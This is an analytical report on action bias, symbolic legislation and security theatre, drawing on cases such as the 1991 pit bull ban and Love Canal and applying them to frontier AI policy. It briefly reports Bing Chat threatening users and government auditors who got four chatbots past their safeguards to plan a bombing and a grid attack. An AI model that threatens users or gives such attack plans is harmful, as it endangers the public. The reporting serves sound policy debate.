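# Action bias and symbolic responses in policymaking about catastrophic technological risk

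## What action bias, security theatre and symbolic legislation mean

Action bias is a tendency to act even when the expected results do not justify it. It becomes a public concern when a frightening danger gains attention and people want their government to respond. The government may take a substantive measure, which changes conduct in a way that can be expected to reduce the danger. Or it may take a symbolic measure, which is a law, accord or announcement whose main effect is to show concern. The two are hardest to tell apart for catastrophic technological risk, the chance that a technology such as nuclear power, engineered pathogens or advanced AI does enormous harm. Most of the thinking on the subject grew out of smaller dangers, and British dog law illustrates the pattern well.

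In May 1991 pit bull terriers badly injured three people in Britain within about ten days, the last of them Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old from Bradford. The John Major Archive records that on 21 May an MP asked the Prime Minister whether the government intended to do anything about the attacks "and, if so, what?" The government banned imports of the dogs from midnight. The next day the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised a ban on breeding and owning them. According to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates, he said the public were "entitled to look to the Government to take action". On 10 June ministers brought the bill to the Commons and scheduled every stage for a single sitting, ending by 4 am. It became law in July.

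The idea of a ban was already circulating. In *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs*, a motion of 14 May, Lewis (1991) had urged the government to destroy all pit bulls and Japanese tosas, another fighting breed. In the Hansard report of the timetable debate, Labour's Roy Hattersley complained that the government had voted down the same provisions in March 1990. One Conservative MP suspected that popular newspapers had forced the change of mind; the Leader of the House denied it and cited widespread public concern. Such pressure also arises outside Britain. In *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, Lodge and Hood (2002) compared dog policy across several Western European states and found that, in the right political conditions, an event as small as one dog bite can confront policymakers with a "forced choice".

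Critics call the reasoning they see in such episodes the politician's syllogism, which the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* made famous in 1988. It goes, "Something must be done; this is something; so this must be done." The argument is invalid because of an error logicians call an undistributed middle. According to Lander University's *Syllogistic Fallacy 2*, the term that links the two premises must cover its whole class in at least one of them. Here the linking term is "something". The first premise requires officials to take some action, and the second says that the proposed measure is a possible action. Neither premise covers all possible actions, so it doesn't follow that officials must take this one. The same form of argument would show that a lizard is a mammal, since every mammal breathes air and so does the lizard.

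To repair the argument, a minister needs another premise, for instance that this measure would do more good for its cost than the alternatives, including waiting. Baker offered part of one. Pit bulls had carried out all three attacks, and he argued that a register of dogs would have prevented none of them, since the police had known the owners each time. The syllogism is therefore a recognisable caricature of the 1991 debate. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, so a measure that officials chose because it was at hand may still turn out to be a good one.

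### Where the terms come from

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, observe that people like to act, often for good reasons. The bias arises when they act out of habit in situations where those reasons do not apply. Patt and Zeckhauser looked for it in surveys about hypothetical environmental sites, and they deliberately set aside "agency" motives, the reasons people have for acting when someone else is watching and giving credit. The distinction matters in politics because ministers who pass a useless rule to win votes have not misjudged their own interests. The Decision Lab's *Why do we prefer doing something to doing nothing?*, a summary of the research, attributes to the same paper this political version, in which politicians pass showy but relatively ineffective environmental rules to make an impression. A hasty law is therefore weak evidence that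 the people who passed it had an action bias.

Omission bias, which works against action bias, is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues established the idea around 1990, partly by asking people about a hypothetical vaccine. Many refused it for a child because the vaccine itself could kill, even when the disease would kill more children. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) found a related bias in experiments and in faculty members' choices of health and pension plans. People with status quo bias stick with whatever they have, which may be an active and expensive policy.

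Security theatre is a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The phrase comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Popik's *Security Theater* traces it to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), which dismissed such precautions as "palliative at best". Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the example of guards who check photo ID in office lobbies. It points out that nobody has explained how having a photo ID makes a visitor safe, yet a uniformed guard reading cards looks like security. Its definition covers only measures that do nothing at all for safety. The slightly looser definition above is more useful because few precautions do literally nothing.

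Symbolic legislation is the older idea, and it came from sociology and political science. Joseph Gusfield's *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) treated the American temperance movement as a contest over status, in which a law against drink honoured one group's way of life whether or not anyone enforced it. Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) emphasised reassurance, with statutes calming the public while organised interests go on getting what they want. Because a measure that calms people can also work, this report uses a separate term, "tension-relieving measure", for one that lowers public fear or the pressure on officials, whether or not it lowers the danger.

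### Symbolic, weak, premature and excessive measures

"Symbolic", "weak", "premature" and "excessive" describe different faults in a law, though critics of hurried laws tend to use the words interchangeably. Fixing one fault can make another worse. For example, a weak law needs strengthening, which would make an excessive law worse.

The dog debates include a clear example of a symbolic measure. In 1988 Parliament gave ministers the power to create a dog registration scheme. One MP recalled in the Hansard report that the responsible minister had announced he would ignore the power even if Parliament granted it, and by 1991 no scheme existed. The vote put concern on record but changed nothing for dogs or their owners. Its supporters meant it seriously, so the definition of a symbolic measure does not require insincerity.

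A weak measure has a real but small effect, and the pit bull ban is arguably one. It changed owners' conduct, since those who wanted to keep their dogs had to neuter, muzzle and insure them or face up to six months in prison. But pit bulls had made only 111 of the 465 serious dog attacks in London over the previous year, according to figures that the Liberal Democrat Robert Maclennan gave the Commons, so even a perfect ban would have prevented only about a quarter of them. Baker would reply that pit bull attacks were the worst ones, in which case the ban addressed a larger share of the harm.

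Officials act prematurely when they fix the terms of a measure before they know enough to choose them well. Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, describe a fishery manager who must get salmon past a dam without knowing what kind of ladder they will climb. The sensible course is to try early designs, watch the fish and change the ladder before pouring the concrete. The 1991 bill was somewhat premature in this sense. Baker conceded at the second reading, according to Hansard, that defining a pit bull was "a problem". The bill still covered "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier" and required accused owners to prove that their dogs were not of that type.

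A measure can be quick without being premature. In the hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American authorities grounded every aircraft while knowing almost nothing about the plot. Schneier (2007), in *The Psychology of Security*, calls that a perfectly reasonable trade-off. The authorities could also undo it within days. Laws are harder to reverse, and Patt and Zeckhauser observe that people dislike changing a policy partway through and that organisations rarely reward anyone for admitting an earlier estimate was wrong.

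An excessive measure, or overreaction, is a response whose costs are higher than the size of the risk justifies. Patt and Zeckhauser's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated it put the expected number of deaths below one, yet in their account the accident effectively ended the construction of new reactors in the United States. But utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, and the death estimate leaves out anything people learned from the accident about the chance of a worse one.

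### Why catastrophic technological risk is a hard case

Dog attacks are among the easiest dangers to count. London had hundreds a year, so the effect of a measure that halved them should have been visible quickly. Yet people were still arguing about the pit bull ban 27 years later. The UK Parliament's *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable* (2018) reported that attacks and yearly deaths had kept rising, with hospital admissions up 81% since 2005. It also found insufficient evidence for the government's claim that the ban was essential to public safety. The rising figures don't prove that the ban failed, however, because nobody can observe how many pit bulls Britain would have had without it.

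With catastrophic risks, there may be no past cases to count. Patt and Zeckhauser write that decisions about the ozone layer and the climate "have no precedents and offer no repeat plays". They compare frequent feedback to market competition, because both tend to drive out bad decisions. A policy against an event that has never happened gets no such correction. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a new rule either halves that chance or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% if the rule works and about 90% if it doesn't, so ten such years are almost no evidence either way. Someone who began at even odds on whether the rule works would need nearly 140 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of two to one that it does.

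Nothing happens when a defence succeeds, but nothing may also happen through luck. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, contrasts a new burglar alarm, which buyers can judge against crime rates, with a national antiterrorism system that had no attacks before it and none after, so its makers can claim anything about it. Schneier (2009) argues that the defences that work best against terrorism, such as intelligence, investigation and emergency response, are largely invisible and do not help politicians at election time. British police used ordinary detective work to catch the plotters who meant to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and in Schneier's view would have caught them whatever target they had picked.

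Consulting experts helps less than one would hope, because on such problems they disagree about the models as well as the facts. On climate change, Patt and Zeckhauser found that economists used smooth models and advised gradual steps, while ecologists, who were used to seeing populations crash, wanted immediate, unprecedented action. Each side thought the other's view was limited by its discipline. People also overestimate how much they know. Patt and Zeckhauser asked thousands of students for ranges wide enough that the true figure should fall outside them only 2% of the time, but it did so more than a third of the time.

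Trial and error can fail completely when the damage is irreversible. A fish stock may decline slowly for years, then collapse once the catch passes some level. Managers who have never crossed that threshold have no experience of what approaching it looks like.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has most of these features. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders can read these frameworks but have no record of averted disasters to check them against.

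### Feeling safe and being safe

Schneier's central point is that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that either can change without the other. People can therefore be secure or insecure, and in either case feel secure or insecure.

| | People feel safe | People feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is small** | Householders with a good burglar alarm, in a town where they can follow the crime rate | Parents who fear that a stranger will take their baby from the maternity ward |
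| **The danger is large** | Managers of a fishery close to collapse, while catches still look normal | Governments after scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica |

A substantive measure moves people around this table by reducing the danger, whether or not anyone notices. Security theatre changes only how safe people feel, which is sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies. The chance of abduction is about 1 in 375,000, so the tags can prevent very little. But frightened parents feel less safe than they are, and reassurance brings their feelings closer to the facts. Reassuring people who are in real danger, however, takes away their reason to demand better protection.

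For a rare catastrophe, people disagree about which row of the table a society occupies. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is small can regard a reassuring international accord as harmless or even kind, while someone who thinks the danger is large will see the same accord as part of it. Disputes about symbolic measures are therefore often disputes about the size of the risk, which a theory of symbols cannot settle.

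### Where the disputants part

Other disagreements are more open to evidence, such as whether people lean towards action or inaction. If action bias dominates, frightened governments will do too much, or do the wrong thing quickly, and slowing them down would help. If omission bias and attachment to the status quo dominate, governments will fail to act until it is too late, and slowing them down would make things worse. British ministers did both with dog controls, rejecting a set of them in March 1990 and rushing them through in the summer of 1991.

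Another question is whether weak measures make stronger ones less likely. Wagner (2011), in *Single-action bias*, writing as an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, warns that people want to do something about climate change but move on after doing one thing. On that view, a weak law removes the demand for a strong one. The opposing view is that a first step makes a second easier, and the dog ban is a small example. Ministers told the Commons that they had to pass the domestic ban quickly because an import ban alone would breach Britain's international obligations. The Act did not end the demand for action either. Allen (1993), in *Control Of Dangerous Dogs (No.2)*, a motion that followed another child's death, called it "totally inadequate" and asked for a national registration scheme. But a death prompted the motion, so the episode cannot show whether the Act had increased or reduced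 the demand in the meantime.

The last dispute is about advocacy framing, the choice of which aspect of a risk campaigners stress. For AI, they usually stress extinction, emergency or everyday harm. Vivid framing gets attention. In 1998 an environmental group made a video of rising seas flooding part of Martha's Vineyard and released it the day before forecasters expected a hurricane to hit the island, where President Clinton was on holiday. The group made the front page of the *Boston Globe*. The effect of such attention on policy is less clear. According to Patt and Zeckhauser, a frightening image helped to produce an ambitious treaty on the ozone layer, and a frightening accident helped to stop an industry that had killed almost nobody. Campaigners who warn of catastrophe from AI hope that alarm will lead to something like the treaty, while their critics expect something closer to the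 pit bull ban.

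## The case that pressure to act produces measures for show

Critics who expect alarm about AI to lead to something like the pit bull ban can draw on several older theories, which together form a chain of claims. Vivid examples spread fear, and frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Officials gain from taking a visible position and avoiding blame. The public cannot check whether a measure works, so people are satisfied with a symbolic one. Different scholars developed these claims for different purposes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

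### How fear spreads

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste and sold the land to the local school board for $1, and a neighbourhood grew up around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976. By early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had confirmed low levels of carcinogens in some basements but considered them no threat. Many residents, including Lois Gibbs, later president of the homeowners' association, did not believe the agency. That August both New York State and President Carter declared emergencies. In May 1980 newspapers reported a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and some residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that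 year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites across the country. Scientists eventually rejected the chromosome study, and in 1982 the EPA reported that 6,000 samples had shown "no evidence of environmental contamination".

Love Canal is the main example in Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, people repeat an alarming claim, which makes it easier to recall and so more plausible to the next person. Some people join in because they have no information of their own and take their neighbours' worry as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. At Love Canal, anyone who questioned the figures risked being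 accused of joining a cover-up. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who start a cascade on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". Lois Gibbs's group once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to stay in the news.

Officials can get caught up in a cascade too. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, a White House commission took 45 days to propose extensive new safeguards against terrorism, although there was no evidence that a bomb or missile had caused the crash. Kuran and Sunstein report signs that officials privately doubted the terrorism theory but treated it as serious in public, because denying it would have seemed callous. They put the cost of the new measures at more than $6 billion and suspect that the measures led to deaths, because flying became less convenient and some travellers drove instead.

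These stories show how a cascade can work, but they are weak evidence that frightening risks usually produce one. Kuran and Sunstein chose them because they illustrate the theory well, and admit to exploiting their readers' own availability heuristic. Their account of Love Canal draws heavily on Aaron Wildavsky, a well-known sceptic about environmental scares. The EPA was drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity of 1978, so the cascade may have sped up a law that was already coming.

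A cascade can also form around a real danger. If people who take global warming seriously fear looking like fanatics, they stay silent, and it may take a noisy campaign to get them to speak. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the idea of cascades the most important he has met in 20 years. But anyone who uses it to argue against alarm about AI has to show separately that the alarm is mistaken.

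### Why a low probability does not calm people

Fear distorts policy more when people fail to discount unlikely outcomes, and Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that they mostly do fail when their emotions are strong. His best evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of something bad. When the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, even though the shock was 99 times as likely.

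Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer "eats away at the internal organs". Making the risk ten times larger raised the average offer from about $71 to $194 (173%) with the plain description and from $133 to $241 (81%) with the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The simpler claim that people handle small probabilities badly has wider support. In one study that Sunstein cites, people would pay about the same to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million.

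The argument is weakest where it moves from psychology to politics. These experiments measured what people would pay, usually in imaginary situations, and none measured demand for a law. Sunstein's claim that the public will ask government to act on a vivid but improbable danger is a reasonable conjecture. Neglect of probability can also make people too calm. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Sunstein's later essay, *Worst-Case Scenarios*, recommends vivid reminders of past disasters to counter such complacency.

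Sunstein concedes in a footnote to *Probability Neglect* that when people cannot assign a probability, they might do well to focus on the worst case. This concession matters for AI because informed people's estimates of the chance that it causes a catastrophe run from well under 1% to above 90%. Attributing public fear of AI to probability neglect therefore assumes that the true figure is low, which is the point in dispute. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object more broadly that Sunstein mistakes differences of cultural outlook for errors of reasoning.

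### What officials gain from a visible response

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in his 1974 book *Congress: The Electoral Connection* that members of Congress win support by taking positions voters like, whether or not those positions have any effect. A voter can easily learn how a member voted but can hardly tell what difference the vote made. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood later grouped the ways officials avoid blame into managing how events look, handing the decision to someone else, and choosing policies and procedures that leave little to criticise.

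Hugh Carey, the governor of New York during the Love Canal affair, behaved much as these accounts predict. In 1978 he was in a close race for re-election, and residents were screaming at him that he was killing their children. He agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. In 1980 an expert panel he had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, yet Kuran and Sunstein note that he later obtained $15 million in federal help to buy new homes for relocated residents. But he may also have thought caution was right, and his actions alone don't show which motive he had.

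Blame avoidance doesn't always favour action. An official who restricts a useful technology also risks blame, and appointing a committee is often safer. Before a first disaster, few voters punish officials for doing nothing. Blame-avoidance theory therefore predicts a visible response mainly once public attention has made inaction the riskier choice. Even then, that prediction depends on voters rewarding gestures as much as results, which needs to be tested by experiment.

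### Reassurance for the public, resources for the organised

The case centres on Murray Edelman's explanation of why the public would put up with a measure that does little. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he objected to explaining political outcomes by "apathy", a state of mind that nobody can observe. He instead studied quiescence, the absence of political demands. A group may be quiet because it doesn't care, because it sees no hope of winning, or because it is satisfied. It can be satisfied by resources, such as money or freedom to act, or by symbols which suggest that someone is suppressing a threat.

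Edelman thought that organised groups and the unorganised public get different things from policy. In his account, organised groups are fairly small, have precise information and want specific, tangible things. The unorganised public is large, has vague and stereotyped information, and responds to signs that a threat is under control. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the relevant passages of Edelman's 1964 book in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010).

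Electricity regulation is an example of this exchange. Customers fear that a monopoly will overcharge them, so the legislature creates a commission to supervise it. The customers feel protected and stop pressing for action. The company still sends its lawyers to every hearing, and the commission approves its rate increases. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, points out that few people object when a commission permits increases every year or two, though the same increases by an unsupervised company would provoke massive protests.

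The symbol therefore helps the company while failing to help the customers. In the passage that Kling quotes, Edelman writes that such laws let organised groups claim more than "would be possible if the legal symbols were absent". He also expected a law's least important provisions to get the most publicity. All of this can happen without a conspiracy, because officials want reassurance as much as anyone, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

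Edelman thought that some laws become symbols, but not all. This happens when people are anxious and a law's effects are hard to see. People who ask for a traffic light can see whether they got one. A new civil rights law may comfort affluent liberals, but it does not reassure a black man whom police have beaten after a false arrest. Edelman's examples already included people worried about "ecological catastrophe", who took comfort from pollution laws without knowing whether anyone had the money or the will to enforce them.

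Catastrophic technological risk fits these conditions closely. The public is worried, nobody can observe a disaster that a rule averted, and the leading AI developers are few, rich and well organised. If Edelman's account is right, symbolic measures should be more common here than in the fields he studied.

Edelman could cite decades of research by economists and political scientists for the claim that regulators often served the industries they supervised, but he had much less evidence that reassurance kept the public quiet. The psychological works he cited in 1960 included *The Authoritarian Personality*, on prejudice, and *When Prophecy Fails*, on a doomsday group. Neither measured how people felt before and after a regulatory law. Electricity customers may have stayed quiet because the sums were small or because they had no hope of winning, and Edelman himself listed lack of interest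 and futility as causes of quiescence. The Superfund law also fits his account poorly. Such a widely publicised law should have reassured people, yet in 1987, according to Kuran and Sunstein, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

### Costly responses and empty ones

The link between availability cascades and symbolic reassurance is weaker than the chain of argument suggests. The typical law Edelman describes costs organised interests very little, but the responses Kuran and Sunstein describe were expensive. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund by 1994, for example.

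Their other example is the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, which did not need a law to do damage. In 1989 a campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA's later figure was one in 250,000. By then the manufacturer had withdrawn the product, and apple growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million in six months. David Rall and Philip Landrigan still defended the science behind the scare in 1998. These cases are evidence that fear can produce overreaction, which is different from producing empty measures.

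The political scientist Moshe Maor has done the most to establish policy overreaction as a distinct subject of study. He defines it as policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, where both can be objective or perceived. He later argued that leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, because an unmistakably large response shows resolve. If he is right, a measure can be both excessive and for show, as the 1996 airport security rules may have been.

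However, if perceived benefits count, an extravagant measure that calms people may no longer qualify as an overreaction, because their calm is a benefit. Sunstein similarly thinks government may be justified in relieving even unwarranted fear if the relief is worth the cost, because fear is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions.

Both accounts could be right if the outcome depends on who pays. Perhaps measures end up symbolic when organised interests would bear the cost, and excessive when it falls on taxpayers, travellers or small firms. Superfund counts against this conjecture, since Congress raised most of the original money by taxing oil and chemical companies.

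### The argument applied to AI

People who apply this reasoning to AI agree that alarm leads to bad policy, but they disagree about which policies are bad. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, says the European Union "rushed out" its AI Act and aimed part of it at a threat that never really materialised. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, mainly because of early fears that deepfakes would deceive people. Anthropic responded by making its model Claude slightly favour certain words, so that anyone with the key can detect the pattern in a long enough text. Masnick expects people who are hostile to all use of AI to use such detectors against writers who use it responsibly, such as those who check their own drafts with it.

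His complaint is about a misdirected measure rather than a symbolic one, since the rule changed what a leading developer does. Anthropic went further than it had to, since the code of practice exempts text that a model has only cleaned up or translated. "Rushed" is also questionable, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the EU did not adopt it until 2024. People who have been defrauded with cloned voices would dispute the claim that the threat never materialised.

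Nick Gillespie makes the libertarian case in a June 2026 Reason article that calls AI regulation both stupid and self-serving. He cites the precedent of social media in 2018, when Congress wanted Facebook to do "something". Mark Zuckerberg welcomed regulation and acknowledged that a large company has the resources to comply with more rules, while a new one may struggle. This is close to Edelman's bargain, in which the public gets a law and established firms get protection from competitors. But a rule can favour large firms and still work, as an expensive safety test would if it caught every dangerous model but large developers could afford it more easily. Gillespie also acknowledges in his subtitle that Anthropic and OpenAI may dislike the current federal controls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are getting what they want.

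Zhang (2025) makes a more academic version of this argument in *Nirvana AI Governance*. Zhang argues that many proposals compare AI with an ideal, risk-free world and assume that government can close the gap without any drawbacks. For example, Chinese rules that in effect demand zero risk would make chatbots refuse useful requests. Zhang proposes comparing each proposal with realistic alternatives, including self-regulation by companies. But Zhang says self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Users cannot see a reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, so companies have much less reason to provide one.

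In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, a participant in the AI risk debate, disputed the assumption that society would ignore the dangers of AI. AI had done little harm so far, yet the United States had issued an executive order on it, Britain had held a summit and Congress had held hearings. Barnett inferred that substantial regulation was likely by default, so people worried about AI should work on the quality of regulation rather than press for more of it. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. The act banned bypassing digital locks even where the copying itself was lawful, and critics say this discouraged security research.

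Barnett only partly agrees with the sceptics. He put the chance that the United States would, by 2035, adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models at 60% to 90%, because he expects officials to consult experts and adjust as evidence arrives. His argument has the gap Edelman would look for, since summits, hearings and orders show that officials are paying attention, but that attention may reassure people instead of protecting them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

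Other critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI Safety" Is AI Hype*, argues that it advertises the technology as immensely powerful and distracts policymakers from existing harms, such as the use of creative work without permission and the exploitation of workers who clean up models' output. She mainly criticizes a *TIME* article by Billy Perrigo, which she considers an uncritical account of a report the US government had commissioned. The report proposed limiting the computing power used in training, and she notes that the limit would conveniently be just above the level companies had already reached. But such a limit would restrict the next models, and the report also recommended government permits for new models and possible jail terms for publishing the most powerful ones. Companies would gain little from those proposals unless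 they expected them to fail. Bender also doubted in 2024 that models could become capable enough to be dangerous, and that doubt now looks mistaken. Her claim about distraction doesn't depend on it, but to confirm the claim, someone would have to show that lawmakers would otherwise have spent the time on the harms she lists.

Joe Buccino, a consultant and retired US Army colonel, argued in RealClearWorld in February 2026 that panic also gives companies an excuse to resist oversight, because they can say that only developers understand the danger and so only developers can regulate it. He wants mandatory testing of high-risk systems that the government buys, outside audits and separate rules for each sector. Gillespie's criticism would presumably apply to several of these proposals.

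### Whether the theory can explain any law

The most serious objection to this case is that its proponents can fit it to any law after the fact. Readers of Kling's essay raised it almost at once in the comments on Econlib. Kling had applied Edelman's argument to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up an agency to protect financial consumers, and predicted that banks would extract money more efficiently with her in place. One reader complained that whatever Kling did not believe in became "just a symbol". Another asked why financial interests were fighting Warren if she was one. A third suggested that they might only be pretending to fight. If that answer is allowed, nothing the banks do can count against the theory, because their support is taken as proof that they own the agency and their opposition is dismissed as pretence.

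The theory of cascades has a similar problem. Kuran and Sunstein say that the same facts can lead to panic or calm, depending on the first reports. That may well be true, but it means the theory can explain Love Canal as easily as a danger that everyone ignores.

People who hold this view can respond by committing to predictions in advance. If Edelman was right about publicity, a bill's provisions should generally get less press coverage the more they cost industry. If people are hiding their doubts, as Kuran and Sunstein suppose, anonymous polls should show less alarm than people express in public, and a poll that showed no gap would be evidence against that explanation.

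They should also give up the idea that industry opposition is just for show. Firms sometimes complain for effect, but they are unlikely to spend heavily for years fighting a law that costs them nothing. By that standard, Kling's prediction did badly. The agency went on to win billions of dollars for consumers, and much of the financial industry kept fighting it.

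## The case that delay is the greater danger and weak measures are worth passing

Many people who study AI worry more about governments failing to act than about governments acting out of fear. They argue that governments do too little, too late about rare disasters, partly because they wait for proof that cannot arrive in time. They also argue that a weak law is worth passing even when the danger calls for a strong one. A person can accept either argument without the other. For example, someone who fears delay may still reject weak laws because they see passing them as another way to delay.

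### Waiting for proof

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to publish safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

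Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a high standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence of harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth in 1986, and Casper et al. think those successes made people discount safety warnings.

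They also argue that the evidence governments see is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a chatbot not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases remain in how it describes people. And lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may count against the company in court, which gives engineers a reason not to write one.

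Their main precedent is tobacco, whose history is set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. A year later, a cancer doctor still told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

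Casper and colleagues ask readers to tell apart the doctor's words, a climate sceptic's from 1990, and a passage from the 2024 letter against SB 1047. The passages are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because anyone could build the same quiz from calls for urgency by mixing warnings about real dangers with what people said about Love Canal. In the tobacco and fossil fuel cases, the danger also turned out to be real, and a list that included Alar, a chemical used on apples, would look different.

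The tobacco case is weaker support for acting without evidence than it seems, because good evidence existed by 1964. Companies disputed that evidence in public and hid their own, which is an argument for making companies disclose what they know. Climate change is a closer match to AI, because the early case for action rested on forecasts of damage that nobody had yet observed. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

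### Rules that gather evidence

Casper and colleagues make a fairly modest proposal. They distinguish limits on what developers may do with their systems from process rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a limit and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a limit, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

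Their 15 objectives include requiring developers to:

- register frontier systems with the government, even if they never release them
- let independent assessors examine the risks and publish a report
- document whether they have a way to shut a system down
- report serious incidents promptly

Governments would also protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI risks. Casper and colleagues counted that, in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, the institute.

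One objective that no government had adopted was to require developers to write down the risks they find and what they did about them. Courts could then compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and an injured person's lawyer could show that a rival took more care. This would give each developer a reason to match the best practice in the industry. Without the duty to document, a developer is safer in court if it never writes the risks down.

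People who had asked for more evidence have since moved towards this position, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about limits. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article in which 17 authors argued for a high standard of evidence before governments made major commitments, and noted that five of the 17 had industry ties not disclosed in the article. Many of the 17 later argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that policy should also help to generate evidence.

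In response to the objection that their rules would burden developers, Casper and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things the rules require. If so, the rules would change little at those companies at first. They would be useful because they would stop companies from quietly dropping their promises and would also apply to developers who never made any.

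Documents can also overwhelm the officials who read them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that organisations send to US regulators, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. An agency with a few dozen staff could receive all the paperwork on the list and learn little from it. Process rules therefore need funding for expert staff, so they cost more than they appear to.

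Some evidence emerges without any new law. In June 2025, nine months after the veto, Bommasani and colleagues reported growing evidence that models could help novices make biological and chemical weapons, much of it from the developers' own publications. Government auditors can also run tests. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and persuaded four leading chatbots to plan a bombing and a strike on the electricity grid in usable detail, taking less than 12 hours each time. But auditors can test only released products, and the developers could have kept their results private. Mandatory registration and reporting would cover both gaps.

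### Governments left behind

In 2026 the complaint that governments were too slow became common. In June the head of Britain's financial regulator said that regulation could not keep pace with AI (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). A week later Moon reported a similar warning from a United Nations panel (*UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, 2026). In September the New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers and experts and described one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policy on it (summarised in Parekh, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, 2026). In April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, two members of Congress, one from each party, had drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later the bill had stalled, along with dozens of others.

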